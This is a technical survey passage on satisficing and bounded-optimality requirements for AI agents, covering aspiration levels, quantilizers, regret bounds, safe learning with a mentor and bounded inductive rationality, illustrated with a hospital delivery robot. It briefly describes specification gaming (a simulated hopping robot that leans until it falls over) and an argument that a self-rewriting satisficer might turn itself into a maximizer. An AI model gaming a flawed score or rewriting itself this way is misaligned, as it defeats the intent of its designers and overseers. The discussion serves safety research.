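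The economists' claim matters more for a theory of human choice than for a specification. A designer can compute a threshold of 0.8 by maximizing and then require the agent to stop at the first offer above it. An inspector can check that the agent does so without deciding whether the economists are right.

### Where the level comes from

Simon thought people's aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A seller who gets no acceptable offers eventually accepts less, so in the long run some option is usually satisfactory. Reinhard Selten later developed a theory in which a person has a separate aspiration level for each of several goals and raises or lowers them depending on what is feasible.

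Relaxing the standard after each failure is sensible during a search, but it makes the standard a poor test of how well the search went. If the hospital robot's required stopping distance grew every time it failed to stop, the robot would soon meet the requirement without stopping any sooner. Foster describes a satisficing criterion for software agents as an absolute standard adjusted for context and resources, and says its formal foundations still have to be developed. Part of that work is to specify who may adjust the standard, because an agent's score shows little if the agent can adjust the standard itself.

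An alternative is to base the required level of performance on whoever does the job now, as United Nations Regulation 157 does for automated driving. The regulation, which came into force in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without a driver's attention. For risks that its specific rules do not cover, it requires the car to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Attached guidance gives figures for this driver's performance. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

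Let $v$ be the speed at which the gap is closing, $\tau = 1.15$ seconds the total delay, $b = 0.6$ seconds the time for braking to build up, and $A$ the full deceleration. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the model driver avoids a collision when the gap is at least

$$v(\tau + b) - \frac{A b^2}{6} + \frac{(v - Ab/2)^2}{2A}.$$

Suppose the automated car is traveling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, so the gap closes at 5.6 meters per second. The formula gives 10 meters. If the other car cuts in 12 meters ahead, the automated car has to avoid it. If it cuts in 6 meters ahead, the model driver would crash too, so a crash is acceptable by this standard. The result depends heavily on how the model driver is defined, since a total delay of 1.5 seconds would raise the distance from 10 meters to 12.

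The human standard is feasible because people already meet it, and nobody has to know what perfect driving would be to set it. But it may be too low for a machine. A car that needed only 0.2 seconds to react could avoid the collision from 4.7 meters, and the human standard would not require it to do so.

Amendments in 2022 raised the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. UN regulators also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026.

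Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same phrase but applies it differently. It requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads will be safer overall. The government began gathering evidence for these principles in 2025 and planned to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

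A level of safety is closer to an average, whereas the UN's model driver sets a standard for each cut-in, so the two can conflict. An automated car avoids the crashes that human drivers cause by drinking or falling asleep. It might have half as many crashes as careful people do, yet sometimes hit a cyclist whom any of them would have seen. Whether that car is acceptable depends on whether the level applies to its whole record or to each situation.

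### What a threshold lets through

If a robot is required only to deliver medicine within ten minutes, it may take a quiet route or lock the corridor doors so that nobody gets in its way. Both satisfy the requirement. A threshold doesn't rank the actions that meet it, so the agent's choice among them depends on details of its program, such as the order in which it considers them.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that the problem is worse for an agent that can rewrite itself. On average, an agent that maximizes a given utility gets at least as much of it as one that satisfices. So if an agent needs a complicated strategy to reach the required level of utility but can easily rewrite itself, its simplest way to succeed may be to become a maximizer.

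A comment on the post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, so her expected total would be nine. Becoming a maximizer would therefore let her meet her target.

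Other commenters replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal. And an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. I think the word "want" in the title is too strong, though the argument establishes that a threshold alone permits an agent to become a maximizer or build one.

 

The post and its comments also discuss two readings of the level. If it applies to the expected number of paperclips, a gamble with one chance in $10^{100}$ of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips is good enough, because its expected value is ten. Having the agent maximize $\mathbb{E}[\min(U, 9)]$, where $U$ is the number of paperclips, rules this out because paperclips beyond the ninth add no value. But this agent is again a maximizer, so once it has made nine paperclips it may keep recounting them to raise its confidence from 99.9%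 to 99.99%. Similarly, a robot that maximizes its chance of delivering within ten minutes has a reason to lock the doors even if it would almost certainly have been on time.

The designer could require only a 99% chance of success. The agent would then have no reason to aim higher, but locking the doors would still meet the requirement. To rule that out, the designer must also restrict how the agent reaches 99%.

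### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a restriction of this kind, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as how often human porters take each route. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. With $q = 0.1$, it chooses among the best tenth of what porters do, keeping the relative frequencies of those actions.

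No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If $c(a)$ is some harm from action $a$ that the designer forgot to include in the utility function, and $P_q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$, then

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of the routes porters take causes at most ten times the porters' expected harm, whatever the harm is. Suppose one of 1,000 equally common routes looks fastest because it cuts through an operating theater. A maximizer would take it on every trip, while the quantilizer would take it on average once in 100 trips. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

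This specifies what the agent does above the threshold and answers part of Armstrong's objection. Building a maximizer is often a good way to reach the threshold, but porters don't build maximizers, so a quantilizer based on their behavior won't either.

A robot short of time can get a similar guarantee with little computation. Suppose it draws 30 routes at random from the porters' distribution, simulates them, and takes the best. The chance that a given route is among the 30 is at most 30 times its base probability, so the expected harm is at most 30 times the porters'. The chance that at least one of the 30 is in the top tenth is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%. The robot therefore meets a probabilistic threshold without ranking every route.

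Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines how selective to be. If the forgotten harm averages at most $k$ under the base distribution, the true performance of a quantilizer is at least its average score minus $k/q$. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.005. The guaranteed performance is then

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.005}{q},$$

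which is highest at $q = 0.1$, where it equals 0.90. Copying the porters exactly ($q = 1$) guarantees 0.495. So does picking from the top 1%, because the possible harm has grown as fast as the score.

The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Without one, good effects that the score omits could offset terrible harms in the average, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions. Carey proves that if the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

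Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize those points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. On a pinball game, the one task that met the conditions of the theorem, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The programs had to estimate the distribution from samples of human play, and the theorem doesn't cover estimation errors.

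Repeated decisions cause a more basic problem. If an agent separately picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as in the base distribution, which makes the bound useless. The agent can instead quantilize over whole policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this and concludes that it is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization, but this helps little if the agent can't optimize in time.

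### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers still favor high scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent without that preference. The user gives the agent a set of acceptable average totals, called an aspiration set, which can have upper as well as lower limits and cover several quantities. The paper's example is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most one euro each.

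*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest case, which has one quantity and one target for its expected value. Suppose the robot's target is 0.7 and it picks an action that is equally likely to lead to a quiet wing or a crowded one. From the quiet wing, its later choices can produce any average from 0.6 to 1.0, and from the crowded wing any average from 0.2 to 0.6. Before it knows which wing it will reach, it can therefore achieve any expected value from 0.4 to 0.8. The target is three quarters of the way up that range, so the robot aims three quarters of the way up the range for whichever wing it reaches, which is 0.9 in the quiet wing and 0.5 in the crowded one. These average 0.7, and the robot repeats the procedure at the next step.

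If the target were 0.9, this action, worth 0.8, would fall short. The robot could still average 0.9 by taking it a third of the time and an action worth 0.95 the rest of the time.

Because many actions can be part of such a mixture, the designer can add other preferences, such as avoiding side effects or states from which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against fully maximizing these preferences either, and suggest choosing partly at random.

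The method can also express probability thresholds. If a quantity is 1 when the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a collision, and the aspiration set can limit it to, for example, one in a million. For ordinary quantities, though, the guarantee covers only the average. A robot could meet a target of 0.8 by producing 1 on four trips out of five and 0 on the fifth. Choosing actions with less variable results reduces this variation, but the basic guarantee does not require it.

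The agent can meet the target without knowing the best policy. For one quantity, two policies with known averages on either side of the target are enough. But the agent needs a correct model of its surroundings in which no state recurs, and the preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. For the hospital floor, with its $4 \times 10^{15}$ arrangements of people, preparation would take far too long, so the robot would need a much coarser model.

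### Turning down something better

Philosophers have debated a purer kind of satisficing, in which the agent settles for less despite knowing of a better option with no extra drawbacks. Michael Slote defends it in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) with the example of someone who turns down an afternoon snack they would enjoy, and which would do no harm, because they are fine as they are. Slote thinks this can be rational, and that morality may likewise permit an act that is good enough when a better one is available.

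Ben Bradley replied in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that moral theories of this type permit people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose an orderly would deliver medicine in two minutes, but the robot takes it and delivers it in nine, within the ten-minute limit. A theory that considers only whether the result is good enough permits this, though it seems obviously wrong.

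An agent that stops searching at 0.85 doesn't know whether a better option exists, and finding out would take time. Bradley's objection has little force against this agent because it isn't refusing a known 0.95. Simon's seller is in the same position, and takes the highest offer when several acceptable ones arrive on the same day.

The objection does apply to an anytime planner that has found routes of quality 0.85 and 0.95 and uses the worse one. To exclude this, a requirement can add that the agent must use the best answer it has when its time runs out. This rule is very easy to check, but it is safe only if the quality scores are reliable. If the 0.95 route is the one through the operating theater, the rule makes the robot take it, and choosing at random among the acceptable routes would be better.

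## Bounding the shortfall over many decisions

An aspiration level applies to one result at a time. For an agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, a requirement can instead limit its regret, which is its total loss compared with some benchmark.

Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds the agent picks one of $K$ options, and that option $i$ costs $\ell_t(i)$ in round $t$, where every cost lies between 0 and 1. If $a_t$ is the option the agent picks, its regret against the best fixed option is

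$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(i).$$

The usual requirement is that regret grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. An agent can meet this requirement and still do badly in many individual rounds.

### Choosing the benchmark

The best fixed option can be a weak benchmark. Suppose the hospital robot makes 10,000 trips, half of them in the morning. The east corridor has a loss of 0.2 per trip in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon, and the west corridor has the reverse. Either corridor gives a total loss of 4,000, so a robot that always goes east has zero regret against the best fixed corridor. Going east in the morning and west in the afternoon would give a total loss of only 2,000, so the same robot has a regret of 2,000 against that policy.

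The full optimum, which takes the option with the lowest loss in every round, can be too demanding a benchmark. Suppose a coin toss before each trip decides which of two corridors has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1. Over 10,000 trips, the full optimum has a total loss of 0, while a robot that can't see the coin has a total loss of 5,000 on average, however fast its processor is.

Many requirements therefore measure the shortfall against the best policy in some chosen class. An algorithm designed for fixed options can also handle this by treating each policy as one option.

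### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, limits regret against the best fixed option however the losses are generated. It requires the agent to learn, after each round, the loss every option would have incurred.

The agent has to choose at random, because the environment could exploit predictable choices. With two options, it could assign a loss of 1 to the option the agent will choose and 0 to the other in every round. Over $T$ rounds, the agent's total loss would be $T$, while one of the two options would have a total loss of at most $T/2$.

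Let $L_{t-1}(i)$ be the total cost of option $i$ before round $t$. Hedge picks option $i$ with probability

$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ controls how quickly it abandons options that have done badly. To bound the regret, let $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_t(i)}$, which starts at $K$. If $L^*$ is the final cost of the best option, then $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$, since the best option alone contributes that much. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that a round in which the agent's expected cost is $\bar\ell_t$ multiplies $W$ by at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$. If $\bar L$ is the agent's total expected cost, it follows that

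$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le K e^{-\eta \bar L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar L - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Freund and Schapire.

With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043 and each of the two terms is 53.7, so the expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. The textbook notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a simpler proof that gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, or 215, for the same algorithm. When a designer compares two algorithms by their bounds, the difference may therefore come only from the proofs.

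The bound grows slowly with the number of options. It is 263 for a million policies, compared with 107 for 10 options, although Hedge then has to update a million weights after every trip. Missing information raises the bound more. A robot usually learns the outcome only for the route it took, and the standard bound for a version of Hedge that works with this feedback is $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or 679 for 10 options.

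*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the regret rate $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ in the worst case, but that this bound is often pessimistic. On easy problems, always choosing the option that has done best so far can keep regret constant, though this rule has no guarantee on hard problems.

The exact best guarantee is harder to find because it depends on the most damaging sequence of costs. For up to four options, that sequence comes from ranking the options by their results so far and tossing a coin to favor either the odd or the even ranks. This pattern is not the worst for five options, contrary to a conjecture that it was worst for any number. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that for six or more options, no fixed pattern of ranks is always the worst. In a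 version of the problem that ends at a random time, the exact value is known only for up to five options, so a designer with ten has to use bounds.

### Bounds that hold at every stopping time

The best learning rate depends on $T$, which the designer may not know. If the robot uses the best rate for 10,000 trips but makes a million, the bound is 5,419, compared with 1,073 under the best rate for a million trips.

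One remedy for an unknown horizon is to restart Hedge with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the doubling schedule for contract algorithms. This makes the bound at most 3.4 times as large as for a known horizon. Gradually lowering the learning rate works better. With $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ in round $t$, regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every $T$, so the bound holds no matter who stops the robot, or when or why. After 10,000 rounds with 10 options the bound is 152, which is $\sqrt 2$ times the bound for a known horizon.

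*Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) reports that, in some environments, regret grows in proportion to $T$ if the learner uses the best algorithm for a known horizon and treats every round as the last.

These bounds are for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might reduce the extra regret, but with two options none can eliminate it. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best guarantee that holds at every time $t$ is about $0.653\sqrt t$. When the horizon $T$ is known, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of at most $\sqrt{T/2\pi} + 1.3$. After 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 65 and 41. When *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) appeared, it was still unknown whether a gap remains with very many options.

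### When the benchmark is too hard to compute

Suppose the robot leaves the pharmacy each day, visits 20 wards and returns. It has about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible tours. Hedge's regret bound would still be modest, at 456 over 10,000 days, but the robot can't store a weight for each tour.

It also can't easily work out which tour would have been best. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard even if all the travel times are known, and *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) argues that an efficient algorithm is therefore unlikely to achieve low regret in the ordinary sense. But if the distances obey the triangle inequality, efficient algorithms can find a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. For another hard problem, covering all the edges of a network with the cheapest set of nodes, they can find a set that costs at most twice the minimum.

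Kakade, Kalai and Ligett (2007), in *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms*, therefore lower the benchmark by the same factor. If an approximation algorithm always finds a solution that costs at most $\alpha$ times the optimum, the regret becomes

$$R_T^\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^T c(s_t, w_t) - \alpha \min_s \sum_{t=1}^T c(s, w_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the agent's decision in round $t$, $w_t$ describes that day's conditions, and the cost $c$ is linear in $w_t$. They show how to turn any such approximation algorithm into one that makes repeated decisions with low regret in this sense, at the price of a polynomial increase in running time.

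This makes the requirement achievable but weaker. If the best fixed tour takes 40 minutes a day, a robot that takes 60 minutes every day has no regret with $\alpha = 1.5$. The requirement allows this even if the approximation algorithm usually does much better than its guarantee.

### One decision after many simulations

A planner that simulates routes before the robot moves loses only time by simulating a bad one, so only the route it finally recommends matters. Its simple regret after $n$ simulations is the value of the best route minus the value of the recommended one.

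Suppose two routes have average values of 0.9 and 0.5, and each simulation gives a noisy result between 0 and 1. A planner that simulates each route 50 times has a cumulative regret of $50 \times 0.4 = 20$. But the chance that the worse route comes out ahead is at most $e^{-50 \times 0.4^2}$, or about 1 in 3,000, so the expected simple regret is at most about 0.00013. A planner can therefore have a low simple regret without a low cumulative regret. A low cumulative regret does make a low simple regret possible, because the planner can pick one of its $n$ simulations at random and recommend the route it used, which gives an expected loss of $R_n/n$.

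Many planners search a tree of possible action sequences with UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees). Each simulation starts at the root and, at every fork, takes the branch with the highest value of

$$\bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the branch's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of simulations that took it, and $p$ is the number that reached the fork. The square root is a bonus for branches that UCT has seldom tried. In the long run UCT's regret grows only logarithmically, which sounds excellent.

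*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree on which UCT takes extremely long to reach its long-run behavior. The tree has $D$ forks in a row. Turning off at the first fork earns $1 - 1/D$, at the second $1 - 2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last, while going straight on at every fork earns 1. Until UCT has reached the end once, going further always looks worse than turning off.

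The growth is easiest to see for a variant that Coquelin and Munos expected to be safer, which replaces $2\ln p$ with $\sqrt p$. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have gone straight on at least $d$ times when the planner is first about to reach the end. To go straight on once more, it needs a bonus of at least $1/D$ to make up for the lower average, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}} \ge \frac1D, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{D^2}\right)^2.$$

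Each fork closer to the root therefore roughly squares the number of simulations. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof. By its formula, a tree with 32 forks takes at least $2^{1024}$ simulations, whereas trying every action sequence of that length would take $2^{32}$, about four billion. Ordinary UCT is even worse, with a tower of exponentials whose height grows with $D$. The search rule of the Go program AlphaGo also has a doubly exponential worst case if its neural network rates both branches equally.

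In this tree UCT's failure would do the robot little harm, because turning off at the first of 32 forks earns 0.97, a simple regret of only 0.03. But if every reward except the final 1 is half as large, UCT still needs at least $2^{64}$ simulations by the same argument, which would take about 585,000 years at a million per second. Until then the planner recommends a route worth 0.48, although one worth 1 exists.

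Coquelin and Munos also propose safer versions of UCT, but the regret bounds for these versions grow in proportion to $2^D$, so the algorithms may do no better than searching the whole tree. Ordinary UCT can take advantage of similar values in nearby branches, and it has played Go well with a limited number of simulations. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case analyses don't explain that success. A requirement for a UCT planner needs either evidence about the trees the planner will search or a separate check on its answers.

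### Late answers and rare disasters

Regret bounds are stated in rounds rather than seconds, and they apply to an agent that has a decision ready in every round. If the robot is late on 2% of its 10,000 trips and each late decision incurs a loss of 1, lateness can add as much as 200 to its regret, nearly twice Hedge's bound on the rest of its regret.

Achieving low regret may also require slow algorithms in some problems. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies benchmarks that switch between a few fixed choices. If a conjecture about finding hidden structures in random hypergraphs is true, polynomial-time algorithms can't always achieve the regret possible with unlimited computation, even when the benchmark switches between only two choices.

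A low average loss can also include disasters. If a collision counts as a loss of 1, a regret of 107 allows 107 more collisions than the best fixed route would cause, and that route may cause some too. The designer could instead treat a collision as 10,000 times worse than a minute's delay. Since losses must stay between 0 and 1, a minute's delay then counts as 0.0001, and a regret of 107 allows over a million minutes of delay, or 107 minutes per trip. The bound still holds but is too loose to usefully limit ordinary delays.

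### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Hedge's guarantee compares losses in the situations the agent actually meets. If the robot falls down the stairs on its first trip, every option, including the best one, has a loss of 1 from then on, so the robot's regret stops growing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticize such regret bounds for allowing a catastrophe as long as the agent does its best afterwards.

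Comparing the robot with one that never fell solves this problem but makes the requirement impossible to meet without further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose the robot must choose between two identical doors. Every later trip costs 0 behind one door and 1 behind the other, and the robot cannot go back. If it opens the left door with probability $p$, its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ when the left door is the good one and $pT$ when the right door is. These sum to $T$, so one of them is at least $T/2$ whatever the value of $p$.

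Most work on regret rules out such traps by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone periodically resets it. These assumptions are reasonable in a simulator. Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe or a list of actions that cause disaster. In a hospital, this knowledge can protect the agent from stairs, which are on the map, but not from hazards that nobody thought of.

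A third approach lets the agent ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds has a nearly perfect average, but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, both the regret and the rate of questions can approach zero.

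The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards, in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on similar situations having similar answers. Earlier guarantees by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy covered only finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues note that those bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which is $4 \times 10^{15}$ for the hospital floor.

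The newer bound avoids counting states, but it grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. For the positions of the robot and five people, $n$ is 12. Ignoring constant factors, the bound would then take $10^{52}$ rounds to fall to 0.01 per round. The theorem proves that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but a robot maker would need much stronger assumptions to get a useful bound from it.

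A nurse who is three seconds away will arrive before a remote supervisor has understood the question, so the robot also needs a safe action to take while it waits for an answer.

### Counting only the shortfalls

Regret can also use a fixed threshold as its benchmark. If $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the option the agent picks and $S$ is the level that counts as good enough, its satisficing regret is

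$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T \max\{S - \mu(a_t),\, 0\}\right].$$

Results above the threshold earn no credit, so they can't offset results below it. Russo and Van Roy's *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) gives an earlier definition that allows such offsetting. Its benchmark is a fixed amount below the optimum, and the resulting measure differs from ordinary regret only by a constant.

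With a fixed threshold, total regret can stay below a constant however long the agent runs, provided some option beats the threshold. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, achieve this with a method called SELECT, which runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and then randomly picks one of the options the algorithm tried. It uses that option repeatedly and tracks a lower confidence limit on its average reward. If the limit falls below the threshold, SELECT starts again. If no option is good enough, SELECT keeps the learning algorithm's ordinary regret guarantee.

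SELECT has to keep testing the options, because if it tested them once and committed to the winner, the expected loss could grow without limit. With a 1% chance of committing to an option that falls 0.1 short each round, the expected loss is 0.001 per round, or 1,000 over a million rounds.

Feng and colleagues show that for $K$ separate options the constant must grow at least in proportion to $K$ divided by the gap between the best option and the threshold. A threshold just below the optimum therefore makes the constant large and loses much of the advantage.

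The result also depends on the environment staying the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single unannounced change makes the best possible regret grow with $\log T$, even if some option is good enough both before and after. Roughly, a run of bad trips may be chance or may be a real change, and an agent that has to avoid false alarms over a longer period needs more evidence before it reacts. If someone told the agent when the change happened, it could start again and its total regret would stay constant. Without that information, the designer can no longer promise a fixed total, although the logarithm grows slowly, increasing by half between 10,000 and a million rounds.

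Another difficulty is that limited resources can cause satisficing regret even when an agent achieves the best possible average. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 1 and a slow one 0.6, and the robot's battery has enough charge for the fast one on only half its trips. The best possible average is then 0.8. A robot that alternates between the two achieves this average and has no ordinary regret. But if the threshold is 0.8, half its trips fall short by 0.2, and after 10,000 trips its satisficing regret is 1,000.

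Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, extend SELECT to such problems, again with a constant bound when the threshold is achievable. Their method holds back part of the budget, because a policy that stays within budget on average may still run out early by chance. They apply the threshold to the agent's policy in each round, and a policy may be random. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between fast and slow therefore has an average of 0.8 every time and no satisficing regret. The patients who get the slow deliveries are no better off than if the robot had alternated, so if each delivery has to be good enough, the requirement must apply to the delivery rather than the policy.

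### Agents that cannot finish their calculations

In all these versions the agent is uncertain about its environment, but it may also be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has no time to finish. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed this second uncertainty for beliefs with logical induction (2016). Their reasoner gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, like the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. No efficiently computable trading strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner that meets this requirement learns, for instance, to price unpredictable digits at about one half, but the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

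Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a similar criterion for choices. In each round the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The criterion has two parts:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
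- If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the total shortfall of rewards below promises grows without limit.

Their main example is a series of bets on remote binary digits of π. In round $t$ the agent can take a sure payment $x_t$ between 0 and 1, or an option that pays the digit in position $2^t$. Assume the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. Common sense suggests taking the sure payment when it exceeds one half and betting on the digit otherwise. Standard decision theory instead requires the agent to compute the digit, as Savage noted of a similar bet.

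An agent can satisfy the first part of the criterion by always betting on the digit and estimating 0, so that part alone does not constrain its choices. The second part does, as two simple hypotheses show. One always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always equals the promised amount, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. The other always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half, say 0.49. In tests it earns one half on average, so its record keeps improving and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and every other number below one half.

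In the limit, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half. Since its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by following the common-sense rule in almost every round. If the sure payments are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this rule earns an average of 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the sure payment and 0.75 for an agent that knew every digit.

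Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that overpromise lose their wealth, but each gets a small allowance that eventually lets it bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Some extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent were in the same class as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1 without ever being tested.

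The criterion uses only rewards that the agent receives, whereas regret depends on what other options would have given. The difference matters when the environment predicts the agent. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks option A. Suppose A gives a reward of $1/4 + p/2$ and B gives $p/4$ more than A. An agent that always picks A receives 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since B would have given 1. An agent that always picks B receives 0.25 but has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues take this as a reason not to define rationality as minimizing regret.

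### How best to spend a fixed amount of computation

Oesterheld and colleagues state, but don't prove, that there can be no theory of how to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem as well as possible. Whether they are right depends on what the theory has to provide.

A best program exists for a single problem. For example, either "print 0" or "print 1" immediately gives the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, but a theory that specified which one would have to include the digit.

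Suppose the theory provides one program that chooses an action for any problem within ten hours. Someone could then construct a problem with two options, where the option this program picks has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 1. A trivial program that always picks the other option would do better on this problem. So no single program does best on every problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues are right if the theory must provide one that does.

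The argument still allows a program that is best on average over a known range of problems. Russell and Subramanian constructed one for their mail sorter, but it was best only among sequences of 40 given networks, and they did the computation in advance. Requirements for finite amounts of computation are still worth setting, but because of the impossibility, they should state which problems they cover.

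### A guarantee only in the limit

The auction agent eventually behaves sensibly, but this may take a very long time. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the tenth would earn 0.9. The tenth can't win the auction until its total allowance exceeds 0.5, which takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$, it would take about 660 rounds, though the agent could overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime. Both agents satisfy the criterion, because it allows any finite delay.

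For the same reason, no test can show that an agent violates it. A robot that has failed on its first million trips may still improve later. Hedge's bound is much more useful to an inspector, since an average regret well above 0.011 after 10,000 rounds would be strong evidence of a fault in the program.

The criterion is also myopic, because it evaluates each choice only by its immediate reward. It ranks a route that saves the robot ten seconds but drains its battery above a slower one that leaves enough charge for the next delivery. It also requires the agent to try the stairs if a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for taking them.

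## Keeping a safe action ready when planning runs late

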